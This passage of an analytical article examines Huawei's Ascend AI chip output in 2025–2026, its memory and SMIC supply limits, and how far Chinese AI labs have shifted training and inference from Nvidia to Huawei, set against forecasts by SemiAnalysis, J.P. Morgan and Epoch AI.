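Huawei got its TSMC dies by using an intermediary to hide that they were for Huawei. SemiAnalysis puts the number at more than 2.9 million and calls the arrangement a violation of export controls. In April 2025, it calculated that the dies were enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, which use two dies each. Neither of Wang's ChinaTalk articles mentions this stockpile, a significant omission because Huawei relied on the TSMC dies through 2024 and 2025 while SMIC was still expanding.

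Estimates of how many chips Huawei made in 2025 vary widely. In September of that year, SemiAnalysis put shipments at 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Mizuho expected more than 700,000 in total. The Financial Times had reported that Huawei planned to make only 100,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs. Bloomberg's sources said Huawei would make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. That implies about 300,000 910Cs in 2025, less than half SemiAnalysis's figure.

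Wang shared another forecast on X, in which the bank J.P. Morgan predicted that Chinese factories would make 600,000 to 650,000 dies for Huawei in 2025 and 800,000 to 850,000 in 2026, counted as dies of 700 mm². Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* treats these figures as close to the number of finished chips. But each 910C needs two dies, so the 2026 forecast would be enough for only 400,000 to 425,000 of them. Sharing the forecast does not necessarily mean that Wang agreed with it.

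J.P. Morgan's low figure for 2025 is compatible with SemiAnalysis' high one. If the rest of SemiAnalysis' 805,000 chips were 910Bs, making all 805,000 required about 1.46 million dies. SMIC could have supplied about 625,000 of those dies, and the TSMC stockpile the other 830,000 or so.

SemiAnalysis and J.P. Morgan do disagree about SMIC's output. SemiAnalysis thought SMIC would make about 2.5 million dies in 2025, enough for 1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 910Bs. That is four times J.P. Morgan's figure. Morgan Stanley's assumptions also give a high number: 7,000 wafers a month × 12 × 78 dies × 0.30 = about 2 million. Timing could explain part of the difference. J.P. Morgan estimates that SMIC takes eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished 910C, compared with four or five months for similar work at TSMC, so production lines that open late in the year add no finished chips until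 the next year.

SMIC's total capacity is uncertain too. SemiAnalysis expected it to reach 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. Two months into 2026, Nikkei's sources put all of China's output at fewer than 20,000 a month, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026).

Wang's own estimate for 2025 was that Nvidia would ship 1.4 million H20s, with about 600,000 reaching China by June. The American licence requirement in April stopped those shipments, so his full-year figure was never tested. It still indicates how much Huawei would have had to replace. On published specifications, SemiAnalysis' figure of 805,000 Ascends would provide about 2.6 times the computing power of 1.4 million H20s, but the H20s would have 2.4 times the memory bandwidth. Huawei could therefore have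 replaced the H20s for training, at least on paper, but not for generating text.

### Output in 2026

SemiAnalysis expected Huawei's production to fall in 2026 as the foreign memory ran out. It forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks of HBM that year, enough for 250,000 910Cs at eight stacks each. Its upper estimate of 300,000 would take 2.4 million stacks. With unlimited memory, it thought Huawei could make more than 5 million chips. As further evidence that memory was the bottleneck, it noted that in trade talks Beijing had asked Washington to relax the limits on HBM, but not those on lithography machines or access to TSMC.

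Production has instead nearly doubled, by Epoch AI's estimate, because Huawei found other sources of memory:

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Not HBM, probably similar to the memory in phones | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM bought or smuggled before 2026 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM from CXMT and the smaller XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

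Half of the chips don't use HBM. Huawei gave the 950PR, its chip for prefill, the kind of slower memory that SemiAnalysis had dismissed as unsuitable for serving large models at scale. Wang's argument about memory still holds for the other half, and only 16 percent of all the chips use Chinese HBM.

The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM come close to SemiAnalysis' forecast of 250,000, but CXMT has probably made less HBM than SemiAnalysis expected. A 950DT has four stacks and a 910C has eight, so these chips contain only about 1 million stacks, half as many as the same number of 910Cs would. Other Chinese chip companies take some of CXMT's output and packaging ruins some, but probably not enough to make up the difference. Epoch AI's number is not an independent check on Wang's, since its model uses the same CXMT wafer figures that he and his colleagues published in June.

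SMIC can probably supply enough processors for this plan. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s need 2.14 million of the smaller, 400 mm² dies. J.P. Morgan forecasts about 825,000 dies of 700 mm² each, which would yield 38 percent at the defect density calculated above. The smaller dies would yield 58 percent, so the same wafers could instead produce 825,000 × (700 ÷ 400) × (0.58 ÷ 0.38), or about 2.2 million of them. Even the bank's cautious forecast is therefore enough for the 950s, provided that Huawei has enough TSMC dies left for its 910Cs.

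Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million AI chips for the whole world in 2026, about four times as many as Huawei. Because Nvidia's chips are also much faster, their total computing power would equal that of 23 million H100s. Huawei's would equal 880,000, or less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. With Chinese HBM alone, that figure would stay around 1 percent through 2028. By then, Epoch AI expects memory to limit Huawei less and the weaker performance of each chip to limit it more.

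Huawei has released few production figures. At an event in September 2026, it said that customers had more than 1,000 "supernodes" built from 910Cs, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each is a full CloudMatrix 384, they contain at least 384,000 chips. Huawei admitted at the same event that it could not make enough chips to meet demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026).

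## Can Chinese AI labs switch from Nvidia to Huawei?

By late 2026, Chinese AI labs ran many of their models on Huawei's chips but still trained most of their best ones on Nvidia's. In April 2025, Wang wrote that Chinese firms preferred Nvidia "for now" because their engineers knew its software well, its chips were more reliable and efficient in large clusters, and it had dependable suppliers.

That August, Fortune (2025) quoted Wang on the rapid growth of Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer. He said Nvidia had better hardware but could hardly sell it in China because of export controls, which left a "big market void". By this account, Chinese chipmakers were growing because customers could not get Nvidia's chips. Chinese policy also limited Nvidia's sales. Washington had already agreed to allow H20 sales to China again, but Tom's Hardware's *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply* reports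 that the Chinese government froze new H20 purchases that month over security concerns.

### What a lab has to change

Most AI developers describe a model in Python code, using a free toolkit called PyTorch, rather than writing instructions for the chip itself. PyTorch breaks the model into standard operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, and runs each one using a kernel, a small program written for a particular kind of chip. Nvidia's kernels use CUDA, which was released in 2007 and works only on Nvidia chips. Huawei's equivalent is CANN, which has been in development since at least 2019.

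A lab that moves to Ascend starts by installing torch_npu, an adapter that sends PyTorch's operations to CANN instead of CUDA. For a simple model, engineers may need to change only a few lines of their code. In the ChinaTalk article *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?*, McMahon explains why the move is often harder. PyTorch's developers test new features on Nvidia's chips first. The adapter sits outside PyTorch's main code, so nobody automatically checks whether a change to PyTorch breaks it.

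The lab's own kernels take more work to move. Leading labs write custom CUDA code to gain speed, and DeepSeek's engineers also work at a level below CUDA. None of that code runs on an Ascend. Engineers have to rewrite it for CANN and tune it again, because the two kinds of chip divide up work and store data differently. They also have to check that the model still gives the same answers, since small differences in rounding can be harmless or a sign of a bug.

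McMahon quotes an intern who had to use the 910B because his company was short of computing power. He called the experience "a road full of pitfalls". He could rarely find solutions online, and Huawei's own engineers had to fix some of the bugs. One reader guessed that CANN would not be mature until 2027. By contrast, when SemiAnalysis tested Nvidia's H100 and H200 for training, it found no Nvidia bugs.

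These are individual complaints from 2024 and early 2025, but they match Epoch AI's description of the software around Chinese chips as "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable". Wang attributed the preference for Nvidia's software to familiarity and maturity. The complaints suggest that lack of maturity was the bigger problem, and that retraining engineers would not have solved it.

The cost of moving is uncertain. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026) cites a researcher's estimate, reported by the South China Morning Post, that moving an established operation to Ascend could add at least 50 percent to a project's time and expense. If computing were the project's only cost, Huawei's would have to be a third cheaper than Nvidia's to offset a 50 percent increase.

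### Why inference is easier to move than training

Because a finished model does not change, engineers can adapt it to Ascend once, tune the few kernels that take up most of the running time, and then run thousands of copies for months. During training, researchers keep changing the model, and each change may need a kernel that CANN lacks. Training also needs a second set of kernels, because after each prediction the chips work backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust every weight. A small error in that calculation can build up over weeks and ruin the result.

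Labs can also train a model on Nvidia's chips and then move it to Ascend. McMahon compares ONNX, a shared file format for AI models, to a PDF because a developer can export a model from one system and open it on another. Huawei maintains software that runs ONNX files on Ascend. Engineers must rewrite some operations that don't export cleanly, but the lab doesn't have to change its training code.

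Reliability matters much more in training as well. Suppose each chip breaks down once every five years, or 43,800 hours. The time between failures somewhere in the cluster is then:

- 384 chips: 43,800 ÷ 384 = 114 hours, or nearly five days
- 8,192 chips: 43,800 ÷ 8,192 = 5.3 hours
- 50,000 chips: 43,800 ÷ 50,000 = 0.88 hours, or about 53 minutes

These numbers are made up to illustrate a real pattern. The chips in a training run work in step, so one failure can stop all of them until engineers restart from the last saved copy. Chips that fail twice as often interrupt the run twice as often. In inference, a failure usually stops only one copy of the model, and the operator can send its users to another. Wang's point about reliability in large clusters therefore applies mainly to training.

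### Huawei's remedies

Huawei has sent teams of engineers to customers, including Baidu, Tencent and the speech-recognition company iFlytek, to help them rewrite their CUDA training code for CANN. Nvidia won over its early users in much the same way, by working with scientists to adapt their programs. This approach works well for a few large customers, but Huawei can't send a team to every start-up.

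Huawei has also tried to make its chips work with software that developers already use. It joined the PyTorch Foundation as a premier member in October 2023, which gave it a seat on the governing board. It later contributed a plug-in mechanism to vLLM, a popular free program for running language models, so that new models can run on Ascend with little extra work. In *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, a Huawei engineer compares the mechanism to a universal socket.

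CANN Next, a newer version of Huawei's software, adds a programming model like CUDA's. In CUDA, a programmer writes instructions for a single thread, and the chip runs thousands of copies on different data. Engineers used to this approach have less to relearn on Ascend. They still have to tune their programs for Huawei's hardware, and the new programming model doesn't address failures in large clusters.

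### DeepSeek's R2 and V4

DeepSeek reportedly tried and failed to train R2, the planned successor to its R1 model, on Ascend chips in 2025, then used Ascend only for inference. That September, SemiAnalysis wrote that Huawei's chips had delayed DeepSeek's training and that Western hardware still served most of its tokens. These events, in the months after Wang's article, supported his view on training and showed that even inference had moved little to Huawei.

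DeepSeek released its next major model, V4, in 2026 and optimised it for Ascend. There is good evidence that V4 runs on Chinese chips. Observatorio Global's *Nvidia chips*, which draws on the same South China Morning Post article, names V4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 as models that large companies run on Huawei's and Alibaba's platforms.

On 1 December DeepSeek also released DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve models on Ascend. In operating data reported by Chi and Xu, inputs averaged about 98,000 tokens, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each user then received 138 tokens per second. The short wait probably means the system had already processed most of the input in earlier turns and could reuse the stored results. The output speed works out to about 7 milliseconds per token, half the strictest limit in Huawei's own CloudMatrix test, though that test used an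 older model.

Each Ascend card brought in about $17.60 an hour at off-peak prices. Electricity would cost about 8 cents per chip per hour, assuming CloudMatrix's power draw and the low Chinese electricity price used earlier. These figures leave out the price of the card and DeepSeek's other costs, so they don't establish a profit, but they make it hard to dismiss this as a demonstration project.

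The evidence on V4's training is much weaker, and it points towards Nvidia. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek had built its new model with thousands of Nvidia chips that intermediaries had taken apart abroad and brought into China. That model may have been V4, but this is a guess based on the timing. China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek did not respond to the story, and that Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such smuggling, which it called "far-fetched". A model optimised for Ascend may still have been trained on other chips.

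Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, has reportedly said that four Huawei chips match one Nvidia chip. That ratio makes sense if he was comparing Huawei's chips with Nvidia's recent ones. Each chip in Nvidia's GB200 system has 3.2 times the computing power of Huawei's 910C, and *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts the gap between Nvidia's B300 and Huawei's Ascend 950 at about seven times. Four to one would be much too high for the older H100, which has 1.3 times the 910C's computing power on paper and was about 1.7 times as fast in the reported DeepSeek test.

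If Huawei's and Nvidia's chips are equally reliable, a lab that needs four times as many Huawei chips can expect four times as many chip failures. It also needs more network links. The disadvantage for training is therefore larger than the ratio suggests.

### Other models trained on Chinese chips

By the end of 2026, it was possible to train a large model without Nvidia. In June, *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) found that a growing number of Chinese labs were experimenting with moving earlier phases of training onto domestic chips. The strongest example for Huawei came in early December, when the state-owned operator China Telecom released Xing4.1-Preview. The model has 285 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. China Telecom reportedly trained it entirely on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs with MindSpore, Huawei's alternative to PyTorch.

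Chi and Xu write that the 910C is strong at multiplying large tables of numbers but weaker at vector operations, the simpler arithmetic between those multiplications. Engineers from both companies changed the model's design to suit the chip and tuned the training system, which raised training speed by 15 to 30 percent. Most labs would not get that much help from Huawei. The cluster is also fairly small, with the computing power of about 6,200 H100s on paper. Somala and Bye write that frontier models need tens of thousands of AI chips.

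Meituan, a food-delivery company, finished training its LongCat-2.0 model in June on a cluster of 50,000 domestic chips. ByteDance also used domestic chips to complete the pre-training of its Seed-OSS models, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text. Both cases show that Chinese labs can train without Nvidia, but they may not be evidence for Huawei, because Chi and Xu do not say who made the chips.

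These are still exceptions. In July, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) distinguished frontier training, where Nvidia still dominates, from the rest of the market, as the South China Morning Post did a month later. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told AFP in the autumn that Chinese companies were still training their models on advanced Nvidia chips that were either smuggled or rented abroad.

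### Choice, pressure and shortage

Most Chinese firms did not buy Huawei's AI chips when they still had a choice. In *China's Tech Titans Aren't Buying Huawei Chips Due To Overheating Issues*, Saleem relays a report from The Information that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had not ordered the chips in large quantities, partly because of overheating and a preference for Nvidia's CUDA software.

Beijing then began to limit companies' choice of chips. It froze H20 purchases in August 2025, urged local agencies to use Chinese chips, and in September ordered companies to stop using Nvidia's graphics cards, according to Cafetech in English's *Why China no longer wants US AI chips*. When Washington approved the more powerful H200, many Chinese commentators saw the approval as a trap to keep China dependent on American technology, according to The Star's *Does Trump’s Nvidia chip flip reveal anxieties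 on both sides* (2026). Beijing took months to let companies order the chip, and then allowed it only for certain institutions and uses.

*Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites a November 2026 Reuters report that Beijing was withholding approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong. That many H200s would have about two thirds of the computing power of all the Ascend chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026. The 600,000 figure may be too high, because Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in its third quarter. That would be $4,000 a chip, far less than an H200 costs. But blocking even a much smaller shipment would show that the Chinese government is willing to make its labs wait.

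Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen under pressure from the US and Chinese governments. The brokerage Bernstein estimated it at 66 percent in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware. Sigrid Wang, an analyst at Hutong Research, puts it at 55 percent in 2025. By July 2026, Chinese chips had more than half the market. eWeek reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had "largely conceded" China to Huawei. Large Chinese firms have ordered Huawei's Ascend 950PR, though TrendForce notes that Huawei aims this chip mainly at inference.

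Market share understates how much Chinese labs still rely on Nvidia, because it leaves out the chips they rent abroad. Sigrid Wang estimates that overseas data centres supply about 30 percent of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms. Even if Chinese chips provided half of the computing power inside China, they would provide only 35 percent of the total, which is half of the remaining 70 percent.

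Chinese companies also keep buying the Nvidia chips they can get. China Money Network's *China’s Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026) reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have bought workstation chips meant for simpler jobs, partly because their systems are built around CUDA. Companies have reportedly ordered more than two million of the next model in advance. Chinese chipmakers were expected to supply only 3.5 million AI chips in 2026, against demand for more than five million. With a shortage that large, firms would buy Nvidia's chips even without a strong preference for them.

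The new American limits on overseas data centres will force some labs to depend more on Chinese chips. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, warned that losing access could slow development of a future version of its Hunyuan model, and said the rule "sets everyone back in China". Before the rule, the Institute for Progress expected Chinese firms to have overseas access to the equivalent of about one million H100s at the end of 2026, and 2.8 million a year later. Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Even with perfect software, Huawei would need more than a year of production at that rate to replace the overseas capacity expected at the end of 2026.

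Benjamin Ho, a strategist at Maybank, says DeepSeek already has to wait more than a year for the latest domestic chips. He expects Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to cope best because they invested early in their own data centres, while start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax may have to rent from their rivals. At an event on 6 December, MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave the company's newly released M4 model 50 out of 100 and blamed a lack of computing power. His team had redesigned M4 so that its calculations use only about 0.2 percent of the data, and had adapted it to run on Ascend.
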